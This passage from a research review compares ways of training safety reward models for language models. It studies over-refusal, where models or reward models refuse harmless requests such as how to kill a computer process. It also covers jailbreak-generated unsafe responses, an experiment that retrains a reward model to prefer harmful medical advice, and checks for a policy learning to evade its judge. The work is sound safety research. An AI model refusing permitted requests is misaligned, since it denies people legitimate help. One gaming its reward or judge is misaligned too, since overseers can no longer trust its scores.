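Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a safety reward that also judges responses one at a time. A language model judges whether a response answered the request, refused it or pivoted away from it. Each training prompt is already marked as harmful or harmless, and a response passes if it refuses or pivots away from a harmful request or answers a harmless one.

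The judge gets extra information when the request alone could mislead it. For a jailbreak, it gets the underlying request in plain form. If Beam is using software tools, the judge gets the earlier conversation and a description of the unsafe action.

This reward penalises over-refusal directly, but it depends heavily on how people mark the prompts. If someone marks a legitimate medical question as harmful, Beam gets a fail for answering it well. A pass/fail result also doesn't distinguish a curt refusal from a considerate one. When every response to a prompt passes, the rewards are all equal, so the model learns nothing from that prompt under GRPO.

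Reinforcement learning, which included this reward, made the model refuse or pivot on harmful requests 8.3% more often and answer harmless ones 10.5% less often, both in relative terms. The safety tasks included five harmful requests for every harmless one, which may have pushed the model towards refusing. Reflection then merged this model with another trained mainly for coding and reasoning, which lowered the first rate by 4.4% and raised the second by 9.9%. If each change is relative to the previous stage, the merged model refused or pivoted on harmful requests 3.5% more often than the model did before reinforcement learning, and answered harmless ones 1.6% less often.

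In an earlier experiment with the same data and training method, increasing the model's size from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters cut over-refusals by 48.7% but lowered the pass rate on harmful requests by 3.1%. The released model refuses or pivots on 88.9% of harmful requests and answers 81.5% of harmless ones. These figures come from Reflection's own evaluation, which grades responses in much the same way as the training judge, so it could miss the same harmful answers the judge missed.

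*Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026), a research study rather than an account of a deployed system, proposes checks for this problem when a judge's probability serves directly as the reward. Before training, developers would settle on the judge's question and test the judge on human-labelled responses to see in which direction it errs. They would also add claims of safety to responses to see whether these change the judge's probability. After training, they would check whether the language model has learned to evade the judge, using a second reference judge in case the first misses the same failures as the training judge.

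NVIDIA combines single judgements with pairwise training. To train the reward model in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), it paired safe responses with unsafe ones and, for harmless prompts, with over-refusals. It generated many of the unsafe responses with jailbreak templates and the over-refusals with prompts that told a model to refuse. A safety classifier then checked responses individually. Nobody had to compare the two responses in a pair, because the way NVIDIA produced them determined which was preferred. This method trains the reward model directly to recognise over-refusal, but responses generated from a template may share wording that the reward model could use to identify them.

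Written rules can shape a model without being part of its reward. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA wrote a policy on when a response should refuse with a brief explanation, offer a helpline or answer only the harmless part of a request. A classifier then removed unsafe responses from the training examples. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 also use written criteria in training or data preparation, though the documentation is often partial. The survey's examples concern chat, role-play and tasks whose results are hard to verify, so they are little evidence of how these developers reward safety.

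### When developers tried both formats

Reflection compared formats for helpfulness. In the method it adopted, a judge compares each response with a fixed answer to the same prompt and gives one of five verdicts, from strongly worse to strongly better. When the judge instead scored responses alone, the scores for each prompt covered only about a quarter of the available range. GRPO rescales the rewards, so a narrow range may not matter, but it does if the judge's errors stay the same size while the real differences between responses shrink. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives no such comparison for safety. Judging single responses may work better with a pass/fail rule, because the judge only has to recognise a refusal, not measure quality.

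Meta ran a more direct test before adopting P[Love], using Anthropic's helpfulness data. Han and colleagues trained one reward model on ranked pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss and another on the same pairs with a classifier loss. They trained a third with the classifier loss on one randomly chosen response from each pair, labelled as a winner or a loser. The Bradley-Terry model ranked held-out pairs most accurately. The single-response model was only about 3% less accurate, despite training on half as many responses, and the gap became marginal after more than 100,000 training samples.

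The Bradley-Terry model's better result conflicts with simulations by Sun, Shen and Ton, in which classifiers usually did better when annotators made many mistakes. Anthropic's data are probably noisy enough that a classifier should have had the advantage. Real mistakes may differ from simulated ones. The measures also differed, since Meta counted correctly ranked pairs while Sun and colleagues scored the responses that each reward model selected. In both studies, the labels came from comparisons, not from people judging single responses.

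## Whether learned harmlessness carries over to new cases

Meta tested its reward models on held-out pairs from the same dataset that it had used for training, which is the easiest kind of generalisation. In use, a reward model also has to score unfamiliar requests and responses. Suppose a developer trains one on requests for bomb-making instructions and a single language model's responses to them. Four tests would show how far its judgement extends:

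- new prompts of a familiar kind, such as a reworded question about bombs
- new categories of harm, such as help with stalking
- responses from a different language model, which may refuse or comply in another style
- responses that reinforcement learning or best-of-N sampling has selected for their high scores

A reward model that had learned only to penalise talk of explosives would pass the first test and fail the second. The last test is the hardest, because optimisation favours responses that the reward model scores too highly.

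### Training on helpfulness and harmlessness together

Tanwar and Atanasova studied generalisation only for ranked pairs. They trained single-purpose and mixed reward models from six small base models, with three random seeds each. On held-out pairs from their own training data, the single-purpose reward models ranked 69% to 75% correctly and the mixed ones 64% to 73%. In the SmolLM2 family, mixing the data lowered accuracy by about six points for the smallest model and about one point for the largest. This fits Bai and colleagues' finding that mixing data hurts larger models less, although the GPT-2 models showed no such trend.

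The differences were much larger on public benchmarks with unfamiliar prompts and responses. One of these, XSTest, contains both harmful requests and harmless ones that use alarming words, such as how to kill a computer process.

| Test | Harmlessness only (%) | Helpfulness only (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests, refusal is right | 95.8 | 0.2 | 41.6 |
| Offensive requests, refusal is right | 99.0 | 18.7 | 87.0 |
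| XSTest, refusal is right | 98.7 | 11.5 | 86.1 |
| XSTest, an answer is right | 5.8 | 91.4 | 63.9 |

Adding helpfulness pairs to harmlessness pairs lowered scores by 54 points on dangerous requests but only 12 on offensive ones. Tanwar and Atanasova emphasise this interference. On XSTest, however, the mixed models were the best at distinguishing requests that should be refused from those that should be answered. They averaged 75% over the last two rows, while the single-purpose models averaged 52% and 51%. Always choosing the refusal, or always choosing the answer, would average 50%.

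Tanwar and Atanasova identified the 10% of neurons that were most active on each kind of data. Switching off the harmlessness neurons in the harmlessness-only models lowered accuracy on harmlessness tasks by 12 points on average, but raised accuracy on XSTest's harmless requests from 6% to 33%. The neurons that contributed to refusing dangerous requests therefore also contributed to refusing harmless ones.

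The helpfulness and harmlessness neurons overlapped by about 50%, compared with 30% for neurons chosen at random from the same layers. In the mixed models, switching off the shared neurons lowered scores by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks. Switching off the neurons specific to one aim lowered scores by at most 1.2 points.

Tanwar and Atanasova also copied the shared neurons' activity from each single-purpose model into the mixed one. They scored the result +1 if both copies changed accuracy in the same direction and −1 if they changed it in opposite directions. The average on harmlessness tasks was −0.50, against +0.38 for random neurons, which suggests that the two aims compete for the same neurons. The average on helpfulness tasks was −0.04, against +0.09 for random neurons, so the evidence of competition there is weak.

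### How refusals teach over-refusal

Refusal-only demonstrations can cause the same failure as the harmlessness-only pairs. If every demonstration is a refusal of a harmful request, a reward that favours refusing everything fits the data as well as one that favours refusing only harmful requests. The demonstrations do not show how the staff would have responded to the question about the computer process, and a model may well learn the simpler rule of refusing everything.

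Ranked pairs prevent this only if they include harmless requests where the answer is ranked above the refusal. Plain safety labels, however many are collected, cannot teach a reward model that refusing a harmless request is wrong. If a user asks how to end a computer process, an annotator who follows the guidelines will label both the answer and the refusal "safe". The developer needs a separate helpfulness reward, or a label that records whether the response was appropriate.

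A refusal rate alone cannot show whether a language model also refuses harmless requests. A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a test made up only of harmful requests. Adding harmless requests doesn't help if the developer reports only the overall rate. On a test with 100 requests of each kind, a model that refuses 95 harmful and 5 harmless requests has an overall refusal rate of 50%, and so does one that refuses 50 of each. Cheng and colleagues report a 99% refusal rate for DR-IRL on XSTest, which would be excellent on the harmful requests and terrible on the harmless ones.

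Optimising against a reward model that favours refusals makes a mild tendency to refuse much stronger. If a language model refuses a harmless medical question 10% of the time, and the reward model always scores refusals highest, best-of-16 sampling will return a refusal 81% of the time.

Benchmarks for reward models differ in whether they would detect this. *RewardBench* (2024) reports separate results for requests that a model should refuse and for harmless requests from XSTest. Some reward models, such as UltraRM-13B, did poorly on the requests that should be refused and well on the harmless ones. *RM-Bench* (2024) also includes harmless requests, and gets its wrong answers to them by instructing a language model to refuse whenever it is unsure whether a response would be safe.

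*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) gives reward models one refusal and three compliant responses to each of 450 safety prompts. Guessing would score 25%. A model that always chose the refusal would score 100%, so the best safety score among the leading reward models, 96.9%, is no evidence that the model avoids over-refusal.

### New categories of harm

The clearest evidence on new categories comes from an experiment that taught reward models to favour harm. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) took a Skywork reward model already trained on 26 million ranked pairs and trained it further on 1,000 pairs of medical advice, with the harmful response marked as the winner. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote the training responses and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the test responses, so the experiment also tested the reward model on another model's text.

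Before this training, the reward model never scored the harmful advice higher. Afterwards, it scored the harmful advice higher in 99% of the medical pairs and 86% of the pairs from seven other fields, including law, sport and home safety. When Puri and Prakash trained it on financial advice instead, the figure for other fields was 97%. The effect was weaker on prompts less like the training data. On eight open-ended questions, such as what to do when bored, the harmful response scored higher in 17% of pairs after medical training and 37% after financial training.

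The original reward model evidently represented harm in a general way, since 1,000 pairs from one field could reverse how it scored harm in so many others. This is encouraging for developers who start from a well-trained reward model, but it is weaker evidence about a new one, which might not learn a general idea of harm from a few categories.

Even extra training on harmless data weakened the reward model's preference for sound advice over harmful advice. As a control, Puri and Prakash trained it on 1,000 pairs of sound medical advice in which the more polite response was preferred. The model then scored harmful advice higher in 9.5% of the test pairs, up from zero, and the average gap between the scores for sound and harmful advice shrank from 37 points to 3. If a developer adds the harmlessness score to a helpfulness score, the smaller gap gives harmlessness far less influence on the total.

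The reversal barely showed on RewardBench 2, where the reward model's safety score fell from 96.3% to 85.3% after medical training and to 89.8% after financial training. This is probably because the benchmark contrasts refusing with complying, whereas Puri and Prakash contrasted good advice with bad advice. A reward model can recognise a refusal without being able to tell which of two confident answers about medication would hurt someone.

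The same experiment includes a rare comparison between single examples and pairs on new categories. Puri and Prakash trained ordinary language models either on the 1,000 harmful responses alone, using supervised fine-tuning, or on the full pairs, using DPO. They measured how often each model gave the harmful test response a higher length-adjusted probability.

| Language model | Before training (%) | Harmful responses only (%) | Full pairs (%) |
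|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.8 | 54–56 | 67–71 |
| Qwen3-8B | 22.5 | 46–47 | 30–31 |

The learned preference for harm spread further with pairs in one model and with single examples in the other, so neither format consistently generalised more strongly. When the models wrote their own answers to the open-ended questions, between 1.2% and 8% were misaligned after fine-tuning on the harmful responses, and none of 800 were after DPO, which trains on pairs. These were language models learning to favour harm, so the results are only weak evidence about harmlessness rewards.

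### New safety rules

The closest test for labels changes the definition of harm. In *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026) tested safety classifiers that read a written policy along with the conversation. This is an easier test than an entirely new category of harm, because the policy explains what it forbids. They report F1, which combines missed violations and false alarms into one score with a maximum of 1.

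Llama Guard 3, a Meta classifier trained on a fixed list of categories, scored 0.950 on a familiar kind of safety test but 0.131 on DynaBench, whose policies are long and varied. An ordinary chat model of the same size scored 0.734 on DynaBench, so training on one set of rules may have made Llama Guard worse at applying others.

Jiang and colleagues trained their own reward model on both labels and pairs. To vary the labels, they had a language model write two rules for each conversation, one that the response broke and one that it did not. Adding or removing such rules could change the correct label from safe to unsafe without changing the response. To make pairs, they judged a single response under a stricter and a more lenient version of a rule. They also used the human rankings from *Safe RLHF*. Removing the two additions shows roughly what each contributed.

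| Training | F1 on CoSApien | F1 on DynaBench | *Safe RLHF* pairs ranked correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither addition | 0.824 | 0.668 | 66.1 |
| With strict and lenient pairs | 0.815 | 0.692 | 76.6 |
| With those pairs and invented rules | 0.946 | 0.758 | 76.3 |

CoSApien is a set of 200 prompts with policies for particular organisations, such as a film producer or a language school. Adding labels under invented rules helped the reward model most in applying new policies, while adding pairs helped it most in ranking responses by severity. The two additions also contained different information, so these results can't be attributed to the format alone. A developer who expects the rules to change has good reason to vary them in training, whether the data are labels or pairs.

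The finished model also had the highest F1 on XSTest and OR-Bench, another over-refusal test, at 0.941 and 0.831, compared with 0.836 and 0.784 for Llama Guard 3. For these tests, Jiang and colleagues put "Sure." in front of each request and treated the result as the response. The scores therefore measure whether a model can recognise a harmless request, but not whether it would rank a good answer above an unnecessary refusal.

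### Rewards recovered from trained language models

Researchers who infer a reward from demonstrations seldom know the true reward, so they cannot check their result. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Insights from the Inverse* by using language models as the demonstrators. They trained Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters to write less toxic text, using a known reward, then tried to recover that reward by comparing text the models wrote before and after training.

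The recovered reward is a weighted sum of the numbers the original language model uses to represent a text. Training widens the gap in reward between the "after" and "before" texts, and penalises a pair in the wrong order twice as heavily. On comments that people had labelled toxic or non-toxic, the recovered rewards were 84% accurate for the smaller model and 89% for the larger. The abstract gives the figure as up to 85% and calls it accuracy in predicting human preferences.

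This accuracy may not all have come from the models' behaviour. The original training lowered the larger model's rate of toxic output only from 23.7% to 22.2%, yet the reward recovered from that model was the more accurate of the two. Each round of reward training drew 50 toxic and 50 non-toxic sentences, and the reward may have learned toxicity from that sorting, as any classifier would.

Joselowitz and colleagues ran a smaller demonstration, with sentences of the form "The neighbour is horrible", that is more relevant to learning from approved responses alone. The recovered reward had a precision of 64% with no toxic examples in training, and this rose to about 74% as they added toxic ones. The reward learned something from approved examples alone, but toxic examples helped even in this simple task.

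Their other main finding is that different rewards fit the same behaviour. They kept the reward model from each of 60 rounds of training. Eight of them classified comments about equally well, with F1 above 0.80, but some mostly gave high scores to non-toxic text and others mostly gave low scores to toxic text. Identification theory predicts part of this variation, which is harmless because shifting or rescaling every score leaves the ranking unchanged. The variation still matters for a filter with a threshold of zero, because toxic comments scored 1.1 on average under the smaller model's reward, just above the threshold, and −18.6 under the larger model's, far below it.

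Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, tried to narrow the choice by focusing on pairs that the recovered reward gets wrong or scores almost equally. For each language model, they generated 20,000 pairs of responses, one from before detoxification and one from after. They trained a second set of weights only on the difficult pairs, with a stricter requirement for the gap between the scores. Training began with the clearest errors and moved on to subtler ones.

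Patel and colleagues prove that these extra requirements rule out some of the rewards that fitted before, but the rewards that remain are not necessarily closer to the correct one. The method assumes that the detoxified model's response is always better. When it is not, the "failure" is a mistake in the data, and requiring the reward to fit it can rule out the correct reward.

They knew the true reward, so they could measure how far each recovered reward was from it. They used a measure called STARC, which ignores shifts and changes of scale. A lower value means the recovered reward is closer to the true one.

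| Method | F1 | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|
| Standard IRL | 0.760 | 0.709 |
| Extra training on pairs with small score gaps | 0.802 | 0.822 |
| Extra training on errors found with toxicity labels | 0.757 | 0.628 |

All three rows use the same maximum-entropy form of IRL. The paper's text says the method in the second row has the lowest distance, but its table gives that method one of the highest. The method classified best but moved further from the true reward. This makes sense if some pairs have similar scores because the two responses are about equally toxic. Forcing those scores apart can improve the classification of borderline cases while distorting the size of the differences.

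They also tested whether rewards trained on one type of toxicity carried over to others. Identity attacks and obscenity had enough in common for a reward to carry over from one to the other. Threats were the most distinct type. Harmlessness rewards may also have difficulty carrying over to politely worded harm, since a calm description of how to poison someone contains none of the words that mark an insult.

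Accurate classification is therefore not enough reason to trust an inferred reward. If every refusal in the training data includes an apology and no compliant response does, a reward for apologising fits the data as well as a reward for withholding dangerous information. Joselowitz and colleagues see having several plausible rewards as a strength, because a developer can choose the one that suits the task. To choose, the developer needs evidence from outside the original data, such as human labels for the responses that the candidate rewards score most differently.

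### Responses optimised against the reward

Both teams retrained language models with their recovered rewards, and the results indicate that a reward can be useful for training without being an accurate copy of the true one. For the smaller Pythia model, the rate of toxic output fell from 12.4% to 6.2% with the recovered reward and to 6.7% with the original one, a difference within the margin of error. In the experiment by Patel and colleagues, toxicity fell to about 9% with standard IRL, 6% with their method and 4% with the true reward.

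Jiang and colleagues multiplied their reward model's score by a helpfulness score and used the result to train a Mistral model under policies that the reward model had not been trained on. Averaged over the five reported policies, the trained model scored 0.81 for safety and 4.8 for helpfulness. With an ordinary Llama chat model as the safety judge, the scores were 0.90 and 3.6. They attribute the difference to less over-refusal, but part of the gain in helpfulness came from reduced safety. They acknowledge that they did not study reward hacking.

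Benchmark accuracy predicts a reward model's performance better in best-of-N sampling than in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models with best-of-N sampling at N = 16 and found a correlation of 0.87 between RewardBench 2 scores and the quality of the selected responses on seven tasks, none of which measured safety. They also used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning. All those with at least moderate benchmark scores gave similar results if they came from the same family as the language model they were training. Some of the highest-scoring reward models came from a different family and often failed to improve the language model.

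These experiments measure the result at the end of training. To detect over-optimisation, researchers also need independent scores during training, which Bai and colleagues got from a second reward model for ranked pairs.

### Where no direct comparison exists

The available studies cover the four tests unevenly. The table gives an example for each kind of training data.

| Training data | New prompts | New kinds of harm | Responses from another source | Optimised responses |
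|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked pairs | Tanwar and Atanasova | Puri and Prakash | Puri and Prakash | Bai and colleagues |
| Safety labels, alone or with pairs | Jiang and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues, new rules only | Jiang and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues |
| Approved responses | Cai and colleagues | None | Zeng and colleagues | Cheng and colleagues |
| Text from before and after detoxification | Joselowitz and colleagues | Patel and colleagues | Patel and colleagues | Both teams |

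The table's rows differ in base models, prompts and measures, so comparing them does not show which format generalises best. None of these studies trained one harmlessness reward model on labels and another on pairs for the same responses, then tested both on categories of harm left out of training. Theory does not settle the question either, since Lee and colleagues found that neither kind of loss is always better for linear reward models.

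The closest matched comparisons concern helpfulness. The experiment by Wang and colleagues compared ratings with preferences for the same responses. *RLBFF* (2025) similarly compares training on yes/no labels with Bradley-Terry training, using the same prompts and responses. In its single-criterion version, a response counts as a "yes" only if all three annotators called it mostly or perfectly helpful.

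Some benchmark results for "pointwise" and "pairwise" reward models do not compare training on single responses with training on pairs. *PaTaRM* (2025) reports that a 14-billion-parameter model trained to score single responses outperformed all the models it was compared with on RewardBench when comparing two responses, and did well on safety. But *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) points out that the two terms often describe how many responses a model reads at once. In that sense, a standard Bradley-Terry reward model is pointwise because it scores one response at a time, even though it learns from pairs.

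Even a matched comparison on existing benchmarks could mislead. *RM-Bench* notes that the good responses in RewardBench typically come from a strong language model and the bad ones from a weak one, which is another case of heterogeneity. *Reward Auditor* (2025) found that nearly all the reward models it examined were fragile when it perturbed safety items from RM-Bench and RewardBench 2.

Researchers could run the missing test with the *Safe RLHF* data, which include both labels and rankings for the same responses. They could leave out all examples from a few of the 14 harm categories, train one reward model on the remaining labels and another on the remaining rankings, and test which model better detects harms from the left-out categories.
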